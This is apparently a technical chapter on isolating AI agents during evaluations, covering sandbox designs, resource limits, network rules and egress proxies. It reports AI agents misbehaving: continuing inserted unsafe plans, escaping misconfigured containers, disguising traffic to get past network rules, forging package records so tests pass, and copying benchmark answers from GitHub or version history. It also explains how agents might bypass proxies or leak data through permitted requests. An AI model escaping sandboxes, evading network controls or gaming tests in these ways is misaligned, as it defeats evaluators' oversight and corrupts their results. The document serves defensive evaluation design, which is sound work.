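The chance of adoption is the hardest of the three quantities to guess. In September 2026 Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab published an experiment that measures something close to it. The experiment uses RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios based on administrative and technical work, such as releasing software, handling medical information or preserving legal records. In each scenario the agent has four tools: two for inspecting the situation, one that carries out a specific prohibited action, and one that resolves the problem safely.

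To get unsafe behaviour reliably, the researchers used a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified to weaken its refusals. Given a harmful request, this model inspected the situation and then issued the command for the prohibited action. The researchers froze the record before the command ran. They then gave it to a second agent as though it were that agent's own earlier work, with the single instruction "Continue".

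They compared this with two other conditions, one in which the second agent received a legitimate task and one in which it received the harmful request directly, with no earlier work. A protected log recorded whether the second agent itself carried out the prohibited action, so unsafe talk and failed attempts did not count as harm. Each model attempted each scenario once per condition.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inserted unsafe work |
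|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (modified) | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The four models caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of cases with inserted work. The 95% figure comes from the modified Qwen model, which was continuing a record it had produced itself and which obeyed most harmful requests anyway. The other three models still caused harm in 40–85% of cases with inserted work.

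GLM-5.3 carried out four of the 20 harmful requests when asked directly, and eleven when given the same objectives as half-finished work. Between the same two conditions, DeepSeek's behaviour changed from harmless to harmful in nine scenarios and from harmful to harmless in none. Testing only direct requests would have underestimated how readily these models continue an unsafe plan. The modified Qwen model also showed no harmful behaviour on normal tasks, so good behaviour on ordinary work is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are in place.

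These percentages do not measure how often unsafe behaviour spreads naturally. The researchers delivered the unsafe record every time, whereas a real agent might never find the shared board or might ignore what it read there. They also made the record unusually persuasive by presenting it as the agent's own recent work, with the next command already written. A message from a stranger might carry less weight. All the records came from one modified model, and no recipient could pass the plan to a third agent.

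Some of the differences could make natural adoption higher than the measured figures. The log counted only completed prohibited actions, but an agent can also help a bad plan spread by repeating it to others without acting on it. Repeated messages might persuade an agent that resisted a single message.

The low figures for normal tasks are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues calculate that no harmful actions in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the experiment cannot show that spontaneous failures are rare.

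Someone planning a batch can best use these results to check whether a design depends on an optimistic guess. If the adoption rate in the earlier example is 0.85 instead of 0.4, the average for twenty connected agents rises from 1.52 to 3.23. In groups of four it rises only to 0.51, so grouping still keeps the average below one. Certain exposure is a bigger problem, because if every agent in a group of four reads every message, even an adoption rate of 0.4 gives an average of 1.2. The evaluator should then expect the whole group to be at risk and rely on the boundary around it.

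### What cutting links costs

Cutting links between agents does little harm when runs are meant to be independent, but it can spoil a test of how agents interact. If twenty agents can all interact directly, there are 190 pairs. Splitting them into groups of four leaves 30 pairs, a reduction of 84%. That is acceptable for studying how a small team divides up work, but it prevents a rumour from spreading between groups, so it doesn't suit a study of how rumours move through all twenty agents. For that study, a stronger boundary around the whole population would be better.

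Links between agents also carry corrections. In Agents of Chaos, the channel that Doug used to teach Mira a new skill also carried the warning about Shapira's requests. Wu and colleagues cite research in which groups of agents coped better with a faulty member when they challenged one another's outputs or when an inspector reviewed their messages. The spread formula counts only the harm that a link can carry, so by that measure fewer links are always better.

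There is little measured evidence on this trade-off. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier study cited by Wu and colleagues, followed malicious instructions as they passed through several agents and found that defences that reduced the spread could also impair collaboration. This supports the existence of a trade-off, but an evaluator can't use it to work out how much removing a particular link would impair collaboration in a different system.

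A second part of RogueHandoff-20 gives figures for a milder measure, keeping the link but passing on less. The researchers cut the unsafe record off after roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and again told the second agent to continue. DeepSeek, which had caused harm in 85% of cases with the complete record, caused none in 60 attempts with a partial one. But it never completed the task safely either, running out of time in 22 attempts and leaving the other 38 unresolved. The harm disappeared because the agent was no longer getting anything done. GLM-5.3-Flash did somewhat better, with 14 safe completions but six harmful actions in 60 attempts.

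All six of those harmful actions came from the 22 attempts in which the partial record ended with a complete command, and none came from the 38 in which it broke off partway through reasoning or ordinary text. This suggests that a platform might let agents share observations while removing commands that are ready to run. The suggestion is tentative because the researchers did not vary the type of ending while holding the rest of the content fixed, and they did not test whether agents with an ordinary, legitimate task would still cooperate well under such a rule.

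Wu and colleagues propose further ways to make a permitted link safer, such as labelling each message with its sender, separating observations from instructions, and requiring new authorisation before a recipient takes a consequential action. They haven't tested these measures either. To find out what isolation contributes, they suggest comparing matched runs with safety training only, isolation only, both, and neither, and measuring the effects on both harm and legitimate collaboration. An evaluator with a specific multi-agent test can make a smaller comparison by running some teams with a disputed link and some without it. If the teams do equally well on the legitimate task, and the test isn't meant to observe the link, the evaluator has little reason to keep it.

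## Separating execution with containers and virtual machines

Agents that cannot exchange messages can still harm each other if they run on the same computer. One might take over the operating system that both rely on, or use up the memory. Evaluators reduce the first risk by putting a stronger barrier between each agent's commands and the host, and the second by capping the resources each sandbox can use. Spreading the sandboxes over several hosts limits the damage if either happens.

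### From the agent's command to the host

A program must go through the kernel to read a disk or open a network connection, and each request it makes is a system call. In Inspect's sample task, listing the files takes a handful of system calls. The four common sandbox designs differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls.

In an ordinary container, an agent's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, which returns only the files that belong to that container. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes the two kernel features that isolate containers. Namespaces give each container its own view of the system, and control groups (cgroups) limit how much of the machine it can use. A program called a container runtime, often runc, sets up both before the agent's first command. After that, only the kernel's checks and normally a filter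 that rejects some kinds of system call separate the agent from the host. Because all the containers share that kernel, a single flaw that the agent can reach can expose every container on the machine.

A container needs little memory beyond what its programs use. It also starts quickly, although *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter sandbox for agent code, notes that the set-up can be excessive for a single Python call lasting 50 milliseconds. Containers are attractive mainly because they generally run Linux software unchanged and can use graphics processors. They are a reasonable choice for low-risk tasks, or as the inner layer of a sandbox with a stronger outer layer.

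With gVisor, a sandbox's system calls go to the Sentry, a user-space kernel that runs on the host as an ordinary program without elevated privileges. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, gVisor reimplements most of Linux's system calls. The Sentry calls the host's kernel only for what it can't supply itself, and a filter limits which calls it can make. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found that the filter permitted 84 different system calls. An attack written for a flaw in the Linux kernel therefore hits the Sentry, which may not have that flaw. The sandboxes still share the host's kernel, but an agent has to get past the Sentry to attack that kernel.

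gVisor boots no guest operating system, although each sandbox needs some memory for its own Sentry. It also works without hardware support for virtualisation, as Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, notes in its documentation. This helps on rented cloud machines that don't allow VMs inside them. The price is compatibility. *Sandlock* mentions slower performance and trouble with build tools that depend on fine details of system calls, and a few programs use Linux features that the Sentry doesn't offer at all. gVisor suits large batches of ordinary coding tasks, provided that a trial run shows the tools working.

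A microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, which handles the file listing inside the sandbox. When that kernel needs data from its virtual disk, it sends a request to the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that simulates the disk, and the monitor requests the data from the host's kernel. The host's kernel and processor keep the microVM's memory separate from that of the host and other microVMs. *SideKernel* (2026) argues for microVMs on the grounds that an agent that controls its own kernel must still break through the monitor to reach the host.

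Firecracker, the monitor that AWS built for short cloud jobs, simulates a network connection and a disk but leaves out most other hardware, including USB devices and graphics processors. A component called the jailer confines the monitor before the guest starts. *Firecracker*, the paper that presents the design, reports that a virtual machine starts in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MB of memory overhead, and that one host can create up to 150 of them per second. A summary of that paper, *Firecracker* (2020), puts the overhead at about 3 MB, compared with 13 MB for a monitor called Cloud Hypervisor, and names slow disk access as the design's main weakness. These overhead figures exclude the memory given to the guest.

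Kata Containers applies the same idea to container platforms. Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation* describes a single setting that gives a sandbox its own small VM and kernel. Starting one can take much longer than the times given for Firecracker. On METR's platform, Hawk, the first Kata sandbox to use a large software image on a new machine can take a few minutes to start, because the machine has to copy the image to the VM's disk. Hawk's Kata sandboxes also can't run 32-bit programs. MicroVMs suit large batches of untrusted code, and several commercial agent platforms, including E2B and Vercel Sandbox, use Firecracker to run them.

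A full virtual machine works like a microVM but simulates a more complete computer, often using a program called QEMU. It starts firmware and then a whole operating system, which takes seconds according to *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, a page by Fly.io. The summary cited earlier for Firecracker's 3 MB memory overhead lists 131 MB for QEMU. But a full VM can run operating systems other than Linux and software that expects particular hardware, so it suits a simulated company network. It is not automatically safer than a microVM, because each extra simulated device adds code in which an attacker might find a flaw.

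Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of an agent's activity reaches the host in the first three designs. They ran a simple command and then a Python data-analysis script, 100 times each, and counted the kinds of system call that the sandbox's host-side program made. The container made 57 kinds for the simple command and 62 for the script, and gVisor made 33 and 41. Firecracker made 13 for both, because its guest kernel handled the extra work.

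### Five products on one server

That measurement belongs to a larger comparison, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov published in May 2026. They installed five sandbox products on one physical server, left the default settings in place, and assumed a single operator running untrusted code on their own machines. On AISI's scale they label this T0.H2.N2. They compared the products on six axes:

- how much of the host's kernel is exposed to attack
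- how much the sandbox reveals about the host
- whether operators can add further hardening
- published security flaws
- how soon fixes reach users
- how thoroughly the developers test with automatically generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing

Each axis receives one of five verdicts: pass, fail, partial, inconclusive or skipped. Under the study's strictest rule, an inconclusive test counts as neither a pass nor a fail. One test compared a sandbox's privileges with those of the test program on the host. The result was inconclusive for two products because the sandbox and the test program both ran as administrator, so their privileges matched whether or not anything had leaked.

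E2B's overall verdict on leaks is a pass, which means only that no test found a leak. Of its 28 tests, 25 showed properly separated information, one was inconclusive and two had nothing to read.

| Product | Engine | Risky kernel features reachable (of 14) | Leaks (of 28 tests) | Escape-class flaws in 24 months | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 12 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days |
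| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker (microVM) | 7 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 11 | 0 | None published, not ranked | Current |
| gVisor | gVisor (user-space kernel) | 5 | 2 | 0 | Current |
| Daytona | runc (container) | 11 | 10 | 4 | Current |

An escape-class flaw could let code cross from the sandbox to the host, whether or not anyone has published a complete attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave libkrun out of this ranking because they found no published flaws, public fuzzing or independent study of it, so the lack of published flaws may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

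The 12 in the risky features column doesn't make Arrakis easier to escape from than Daytona, which has 11. In a microVM such as Arrakis, the tests normally examine the guest's own kernel, whereas Daytona's 11 are features of the host's kernel. Daytona also isn't typical of containers, because it runs them in privileged mode, which switches off several protections that container software normally applies. Its leaks are more representative, since most of them result from sharing a kernel.

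Over the same 24 months, the five engines had 11 published flaws in total and the Linux kernel had about 3,500. Many of the kernel flaws would be out of a sandboxed agent's reach, but a container is exposed to every one that an ordinary program can trigger. An agent in a microVM first encounters these flaws in the microVM's own kernel, where a successful attack compromises only that sandbox.

The most useful finding for evaluators is probably that a microVM that is never updated may have known holes that a well-maintained container doesn't, despite its stronger design. Arrakis stayed on one old version of Cloud Hypervisor while its developers issued 12 more releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona had the weakest design of the five, but it had all the recent fixes to its engine. These were the versions in May 2026, and the products may have changed since.

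Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine the six axes into one score, which seems wise. They say gVisor has the strongest security on five of the six, but they rank microVMs ahead of it on leaks, further hardening and published flaws. In their separate judgement of how hard each sandbox is to escape, only gVisor qualifies without caveats.

The study excludes isolation between tenants (customers who share a service), which is the closest equivalent to isolation between agents on one machine. Its results are still indirectly relevant to agents, because an agent that takes over the host can reach the other sandboxes on it. But the study does not test whether one sandbox can read or disrupt another while the host remains secure.

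### Containers inside virtual machines

The designs can also be combined. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that frontier models can reliably break out of containers that have common configuration mistakes. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, tests models on such escapes, so the researchers needed a safe way to contain any model that succeeded.

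For each run, Inspect starts a separate VM and, inside it, a container where the agent's commands run. The harness stays outside both. A text file sits in the VM but outside the container, and a run succeeds only if the agent submits the file's exact contents. An agent that does so has escaped the container but is still inside its own VM, with a hypervisor between it and the machine running Inspect.

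The file also makes scoring simple, although not foolproof. During development, the researchers found four unintended ways to reach it without exploiting the container weaknesses they meant to test. They closed these routes and read the transcripts of successful escapes to look for new ones.

This layout works only if agents can't escape the outer VM. The VMs had no known vulnerabilities, and Marchand and colleagues did not test escapes from the hypervisor. The VM also doesn't restrict network access, and the agents in this benchmark could reach the internet.

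Nesting is useful in ordinary evaluations too. Four agents on the same team can each have a container inside one VM, while the next team has its own VM. An agent that escapes its container can disrupt its teammates, but it still has to cross the VM boundary to reach other teams.

### Stopping one agent from starving the rest

An agent can disrupt other agents' runs without escaping its sandbox, by using up resources they share. In Agents of Chaos, an agent named Ash created background scripts that ran endlessly, but they burdened only Ash's own machine. When sandboxes share a host, each one needs limits on processor time, memory, disk space, processes and running time to keep its agent from disrupting the others.

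A processor cap slows an agent down once it has used its share. When a sandbox exceeds its memory cap, however, the kernel kills a process, because a program can't continue without the memory it has asked for. On Hawk's Kata sandboxes, the memory cap has to cover both the VM's memory and the host's cache for the VM's disk, so heavy disk activity can kill a VM whose programs are well within their limit. METR advises asking for more memory than the programs need.

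Disk caps prevent one agent from filling storage that others use. Hawk also offers a microVM called a Nitro Sandbox, which has 10 GiB of disk unless the task sets a different size. When the disk is full, the agent's programs receive an error, but the sandbox keeps running.

The limit on the number of processes is easier to forget. A program that keeps starting copies of itself can use up the kernel's process IDs while occupying little memory. Daytona let operators limit processor time, memory, storage and graphics processors, but not the number of processes. This omission matters more in a container than in a microVM, where the copies would use up the guest kernel's process IDs first.

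Stopping a run at a time limit frees all its resources at once. Time limits should cover the whole run as well as each command, since a background process can outlive the command that started it. Shutdown needs a limit too. METR allows a sandbox at most 30 seconds to close, because a slower shutdown could keep its machine occupied and delay the clean-up of the whole evaluation.

A host can run out of memory even when every sandbox stays within its memory cap, if the caps add up to too much. Suppose a host has 64 GB and each agent has a cap of 4 GB. Sixteen agents could use all 64 GB, leaving nothing for the host's operating system or the programs that manage the sandboxes. Fourteen agents can use at most 56 GB, which leaves 8 GB. If each agent has a full VM with an overhead of 131 MB, the fourteen VMs take about 1.8 GB of that. Fourteen Firecracker VMs, with an overhead of 5 MB each, would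 take 70 MB.

More agents can share a machine if they don't all need their maximum resources at once, but the machine may run out if they do. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks and found that memory limits how many can share a machine more than processor time does. The agents' software used a steady 185 MB or so, with bursts that took peak memory up to 15.4 times the average. An agent with that ratio and a 4 GB peak would average about 260 MB, so fourteen of them would average less in total than one needs at its peak.

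AWS says operators can safely allocate more resources to Firecracker guests than the host has. This is riskier for an evaluation than for a cloud service with thousands of unrelated customers, because runs of the same task that start together may also reach its most demanding step together. Demand also varied 20-fold between tasks in the AgentCgroup measurements, so a single cap for a whole benchmark will probably waste resources on some tasks and cause others to fail.

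Caps also do not prevent all competition between sandboxes. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program for 80 minutes and added a memory-hungry neighbour every ten minutes, up to seven. In ordinary containers and in gVisor, the program slowed down because the sandboxes waited for the same locks, which let only one program at a time change certain kernel records. A container can cause these waits without exceeding its memory cap. With Firecracker, start-up was slower, but the neighbours had no effect on the program after that.

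Limits can also affect the results of a test. Hawk's two more restrictive Kata networks record every program an agent starts, and each program has to wait until the record is made. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another started about 35 a second on the most restrictive network and about 410 on the open one, where programs don't have to wait. This delay alone could lower the score of an agent building software under a time limit. Evaluators should therefore give competing models the same runtime and limits, and record when a limit ended a run.

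### Deciding which agents fail together

The placement of sandboxes on hosts determines the failure domain, meaning the set of agents that stop when a host fails. If twenty agents share one host, its failure stops all twenty, whereas if the evaluator puts four agents on each of five hosts, one host's failure stops only four.

Splitting twenty agents evenly across five hosts, instead of running them all on one, does not reduce the average loss. If each host independently has a 2% chance of failing during the batch, the average loss is 0.4 agents either way. The chance that at least one host fails rises from 2% to about 10%, but the whole batch is lost only if all five fail. For most evaluations, splitting the agents is still better, because repeating four runs is much easier than repeating twenty.

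Running agents on separate hosts reduces the chance of losing them all only to the extent that the hosts fail independently. If all twenty agents call their model through one proxy, and the proxy has a 1% chance of failing, then the chance of losing all of them is at least 1%, however many hosts there are. The connection graph from the previous section helps identify these shared services, because the failure of a service with arrows to every agent can usually stop them all.

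The same placement also limits the effect of a compromise, because an agent that escapes its container and takes over the host can directly reach nineteen other agents in the first arrangement and three in the second. Evaluators shouldn't assume that a platform spreads sandboxes out automatically. On Hawk, sandboxes share machines, and a task can request a type of machine but not a particular one.

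### How Hawk's defaults can mislead

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that, at the standard level, not every sandbox on Hawk has a kernel boundary. Hawk's built-in sandbox definition names gVisor, which provides one, but this setting applies only if the task keeps the default definition. If the task's author writes a new definition, perhaps only to request more memory, and doesn't name a runtime, Hawk leaves the field empty and the sandbox normally runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel.

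METR's adapter for running its tasks on Hawk lets the platform choose the runtime for every sandbox without a graphics processor. As a result, METR lists the kernel boundary at the standard level as "none".

Several people can set the runtime, so Hawk applies their choices in order of priority. It checks first for an explicit choice in the evaluation, then for a task's request for the most restrictive kind of Kata sandbox, then for the runtime implied by the strict level, then for any other choice in the task, and finally for the platform operator's default. If nobody has chosen, the task runs in an ordinary container. Two tasks in the same standard evaluation can therefore have different boundaries, and a reader can't tell from the word "standard" which boundary either task had.

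The strict level guarantees a kernel boundary, apart from the exception for graphics processors, but the runtime that provides it varies. Some installations of Hawk run strict sandboxes as Nitro microVMs, and others use gVisor. Installations that normally use Nitro still run a sandbox on gVisor if it has an attached storage volume. Evaluators who publish results should name the runtime as well as the level.

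A standard container is still considerably better protected than Daytona's. It filters system calls, lacks the administrative privilege that most container escapes need, and has no access to the host's container controls. This protection may well be enough for a weak model on a harmless task.

METR advises evaluators to check the final settings that Hawk generates rather than assume gVisor is in use. The kernel version reported inside the sandbox is a helpful clue, because an ordinary container shows the host's version and gVisor shows "4.19.0-gvisor". Other clues can be misleading, because gVisor emulates some sensitive controls so that they look open, even though using them never affects the host. METR therefore recommends judging a breakout test by whether the agent reached the host.

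## Separating networks and shared services

A virtual machine keeps an agent away from the host's kernel and other agents' files, but it does not limit which computers the agent can contact. When twenty VMs share one ordinary private network, each agent can connect to the other nineteen. If one agent starts a web server, which is a normal step in many coding tasks, the others can read whatever it serves.

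Agents on a shared network can also interfere with one another without exchanging data. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this on Terminal-Bench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Tasks running on the same host shared its bandwidth, which slowed the software downloads that nearly every task needs and left the agents less time to work. An agent's score could therefore depend on what other agents on the host were downloading.

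### Deny by default, run by run

A deny-by-default egress policy blocks all outgoing network connections except those a rule permits. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends this policy, enforced by controls the agent cannot reach. The company's red team, which attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, reports that where such controls were in place, it had to do everything through the agent, and its attacks became slower and less reliable.

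A rule also has to identify the run it covers. A rule that lets sandboxes contact sandboxes would connect an agent to its practice target, but it would also connect every agent in the batch to every other. METR's Hawk platform avoids this by writing separate rules for each run. (The details here follow Hawk's documentation as it stood in December 2026.)

A Hawk sandbox can contain several machines, each a container or a VM. When a run starts, Hawk gives all of the run's machines a shared name unique to that run, and its network rules refer to that name. When a program in the sandbox opens a connection, networking software called Cilium checks the destination against the sender's rules. The connection can go through if the destination has the same run's name. Cilium blocks connections to other runs' machines, even when both runs have internet access, because "the internet" in these rules covers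 only addresses outside the cluster. By default, a sandbox can reach only its own machines and the cluster's DNS server, which translates names into network addresses.

Cilium makes this check at the sender's end. The sandboxes share a Kubernetes namespace, a named group of programs within the cluster (unrelated to the kernel namespaces that isolate containers). METR warns that this shared namespace "is not itself a boundary", so only the rules keep the runs apart. A rule that is too broad can connect separate runs, while a missing rule only blocks a connection. In a batch of a hundred runs, one overly broad rule could let an agent contact the agents in the other 99, even if the rules for those runs are correct. If a platform also checked connections at the receiving end, it would take two mistakes to connect separate runs.

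These guarantees come from the platform, not from the task's files. An evaluator who tries the same task on a laptop with Docker gets Docker's own network behaviour, without Hawk's separation between runs.

### Three settings and a worked example

The author of a task can choose a network setting for each machine in the sandbox.

| Setting | Internet | Other machines in the same run |
|---|---|---|
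| Nothing written | No, unless another machine's setting opens it | All, if the file defines no networks |
| none | No | None |
| internal | No | Only those on the same internal network |
| bridge | Yes | All, if the file defines no networks |

Hawk grants internet access to a whole sandbox, not to individual machines. If one machine is set to `bridge`, every other machine also gets internet access unless it is set to `none`. Hawk rejects a file that sets one machine to `bridge` and puts another only on an internal network, because it could not keep the second machine offline.

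Suppose a cyber test needs three machines: one to run the agent's commands, a practice target for the agent to attack, and a scorer that holds the answers. The evaluator puts the agent and the target on one internal network and sets the scorer's network to none. The table shows which machines can then reach which.

| From | Agent | Target | Scorer | Internet | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
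| Agent | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Target | Yes | – | No | No | No |
| Scorer | No | No | – | No | No |
| Harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the same evaluation |

The target's row matters as much as the agent's because the agent is supposed to break into the target, and once it does, it can use the target's connections as well as its own. Here, the target connects only to the agent's machine. If the evaluator had put the target on a second network with the scorer, a successful attack would have given the agent a path to the answers.

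If the evaluator had written no network settings, the agent would still have no internet access, but it could connect to the scorer. Checking that the sandbox is offline would not reveal this mistake.

Nothing can reach the scorer over the network, so the harness has to carry the agent's work to it through the Kubernetes control interface, which the network rules do not affect. Anything the harness carries back to the agent also crosses the boundary. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a set of coding tasks called SWE-rebench V2 in which the feedback after every failed submission listed each hidden test by name, with its result. The trainers cut the feedback down to correctness, scores and counts.

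### Metadata, strict isolation and the egress proxy

Some destinations stay blocked whatever the task's settings. A machine rented from a cloud company can usually contact a metadata service at a fixed address, which supplies information about the machine and often temporary credentials. An agent that obtained those credentials could act with the host's permissions. Hawk blocks every sandbox in the cluster from reaching this service, the cloud account's main internal network, and a similar service that gives credentials to individual programs. In *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training coding agents, each sandbox tries to contact three metadata addresses when it starts, and the run fails at once if any of them responds.

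Hawk sends all runs' outbound traffic through one public address. If a website blocks that address because of one agent's behaviour, the other runs lose access too. Runs with access to the same website therefore share a failure domain for that website.

At Hawk's strict level, the evaluation lists the permitted hosts by exact name, without wildcards. A strict sandbox that runs as a Nitro microVM and needs no network normally has no network card, so a later mistake in the network rules can't put it online.

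If the evaluation permits some hosts, most strict set-ups send the traffic through a proxy, a program that receives each request and passes it on. Hawk runs a separate proxy for each run, outside the sandbox. For an ordinary permitted host, the proxy accepts only web requests that ask for information, and these can carry almost no attached content. It makes an exception for the code hosts GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket so that an agent can copy a repository, but it still blocks the agent from uploading changes. It also refuses to connect to private addresses, even if a permitted hostname points to one.

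The restrictions break some legitimate software. Programs that ignore proxy settings, such as many Java clients, can't reach the permitted hosts. Browsers can't open encrypted pages through the proxy because they use their own lists of trusted certificates. Some downloads come from a different host than the one in the address, so the evaluator has to find and permit that host too.

Data can still leave in permitted requests. METR points out that the proxy limits the type of request but not what the address or headers contain. If a host accepts addresses of 2,000 characters, 500 requests can carry a million characters. A website can also change its state in response to an ordinary request, which gives two agents with access to that site an unintended channel. The proxy logs each request it forwards, so a reviewer might notice such use, but the log can lose records. If the evaluation permits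 access to the whole internet, the limits on request types no longer apply, and some runtimes also keep no log.

### Why proxy settings alone do not contain an agent

Programs usually learn about a proxy from environment variables, which are named settings that every program in the sandbox can read. Liu and colleagues observe that the model can see and unset these variables, and that configuring a proxy lets programs connect to the network but doesn't contain them. If the sandbox also has a direct route to the internet, a program that ignores the proxy uses that route.

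Liu and colleagues therefore block direct traffic in the network itself. Their sandboxes can reach only a tunnel back to the training system and a package proxy that requires authentication. Hawk's proxy for named hosts also relies on environment variables, but an agent that unsets them loses its connection because the network rules block the direct route. An evaluator can test whether the network blocks direct traffic by making a request with the proxy settings removed, which should fail.

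### Transitive reach

A sandbox's network rule covers only the connections that the sandbox itself makes. Suppose the rule lets a sandbox contact only an internal package store. If the agent requests a package that the store does not have, the store fetches it from a public index over its own connection, which the rule doesn't cover. The agent then has transitive reach, meaning that it can obtain anything the store will fetch.

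How much access a package store gives an agent depends on the store's configuration. A store that serves a fixed list of packages gives little, while one that fetches from any address the agent supplies gives something close to general web access. NVIDIA recommends permitting installation only from validated repositories and blocking installs from arbitrary addresses by default. The store's software may also have flaws. An agent that takes control of the store gains all of its connections, so the store needs deny-by-default rules too.

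A store that keeps what agents upload or request links them to one another, like the shared cache in the connection graph. OpenAI's agents were linked through such a store in July 2026. A public index can also link agents. Hawk's Kata networks have their own proxy, but METR gives uploads to a package index as an example of traffic that the rules don't stop.

The computer that runs the model is another service with its own connections. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised software-repair benchmark in which the sandbox can contact only the model's address while the agent works. The team also switched off web tools that run outside the sandbox, which this rule would not have blocked. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's address, and the platform refused it.

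### Comparing the remedies

An evaluator whose agents need software packages can reduce transitive reach in several ways.

| Remedy | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prebuilt images, with all software installed before the run | Work to build and update; no unexpected packages | Anything useful left inside the image |
| Read-only mirror with a fixed set of packages | Someone has to choose and maintain the set | Answers inside the packages; slowdowns and crashes that affect all users |
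| One store per run | Memory and start-up time for every copy | Each store's own outside connections |
| Proxy that limits request types | Incompatible programs; a list of hosts to maintain | Data inside permitted requests; whatever permitted hosts do |
| No service | Some tasks become impossible | Paths that don't use the network |

Prebuilt images do not suit tasks that need the network during set-up. The *Avalon-M1* trainers could not always cut the network off, because set-up copied repositories and installed dependencies. Dan and colleagues address this by changing the network rules during a run. The network is open during set-up, then closed to everything except the model while the agent works. It reopens for the final tests because 32 tasks download software then. This leaves a weakness, because the tests run code that the agent wrote, and that code could send data out while the network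 is open.

Evaluators have to fill a read-only mirror before the batch starts, because a mirror that fetches missing packages on request is a shared cache that agents can change. When a task asks an agent to repair an old bug in a library, the mirror should also leave out later releases of that library, since they may contain the repair and so affect the score.

Giving each run its own store removes the link between agents but multiplies the resources needed. If a store needs half a gigabyte of memory, a hundred runs need 50 GB for stores alone. The stores also can't share anything writable underneath, because agents are still connected if their stores load data from the same writable cache.

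Removing the service altogether can mean losing few tasks. Liu and colleagues had to drop nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, because those tasks' tests contacted outside websites. The loss is much greater when web use is part of the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

Agents may also respond to a closed network by faking packages they cannot download, as some did in tests by Dan and colleagues. In three tasks, a Gemini model invented records for missing packages or edited the store of downloaded ones, and two other models forged a package version. The forgeries passed the tests in the agents' own sandboxes but failed when the researchers applied only the agent's submitted changes to a fresh copy of the environment and tested again.

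For independent coding runs, the best default is probably a prebuilt image with no package service while the agent works. If a task needs downloads, a separate proxy for each run, limited to a short list of hosts, is easier to defend than a shared store because agents can't leave anything in the proxy for one another.

### What closing the leaks did to scores

The best measurements of what agents do with an open network cover how they find answers, not how they contact one another. In SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Dan and colleagues revised, agents have to make changes that the developers of public software have already made, so the developers' solution is on GitHub. The solution may also be inside the sandbox, because the original images kept the project's version history, including changes recorded after the task's starting point. An agent can read that history without a network connection.

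Liu and colleagues cite results from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. After Cursor closed both routes, SWE-bench Pro scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for one model and from 74.7% to 54.0% for another. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and Cursor's own Composer 2.5. Cursor's stricter set-up reduced the version history to a single entry and blocked the network except for a list of package registries. Because Cursor made both changes at the same time, the drops of 14.1 and 20.7 points are their combined effect.

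Jain also had a model review 731 of the Opus runs. In 57% of them, the agent found the solution on the public web, and in 9% it searched the version history. Jain gives these as shares of all the runs reviewed, though Liu and colleagues report them as shares of the cheating cases. These counts can't be used to divide the 14.1 points between the two routes, because an agent that looks up an answer might have solved the task anyway. According to the same review, 63% of the successful runs retrieved the solution. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%, not 73%.

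Other studies come closer to isolating one route. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* removed the later version history while keeping the internet off throughout. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also removed only the later history, on the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual. Dan and colleagues looked at tasks in which an unnamed frontier model had copied the solution from GitHub, and checked how many it still solved with GitHub blocked.

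| Source | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | History and network together | Opus 4.8: 87.1% to 73.0%; Composer 2.5: 74.7% to 54.0% |
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | History only | Opus 4.6: 57.5% to 50.6%; GPT-5.4: 59.9% to 56.6% |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | History only | Opus 4.7: down 8.0 points; Kimi 2.6: down 5.0 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Access to GitHub | 237 of 351 solved tasks held up |

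Version history alone can therefore change a model's score considerably, but only if the model looks at it. In the second row's study, the scores of ten of the 13 commercial models changed by at most slightly more than a point.

The last row comes closest to a separate figure for the network. The 114 tasks that failed on a second attempt are about 16% of the 731 in the benchmark. That is close to Jain's 14.1 points, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Dan and colleagues don't state whether the version history was still available in that comparison, and some tasks would probably have failed the second attempt even with GitHub open.

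Subtracting one study's figure from another's would be a mistake, because the studies used different harnesses and prompts, and Jain notes that the prompt affects how often agents try to retrieve the answer. Jain found that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro with both routes closed, but in the second row the same model lost almost seven points with only the history closed. Behavior also differs between models. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, only 32 of 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site.

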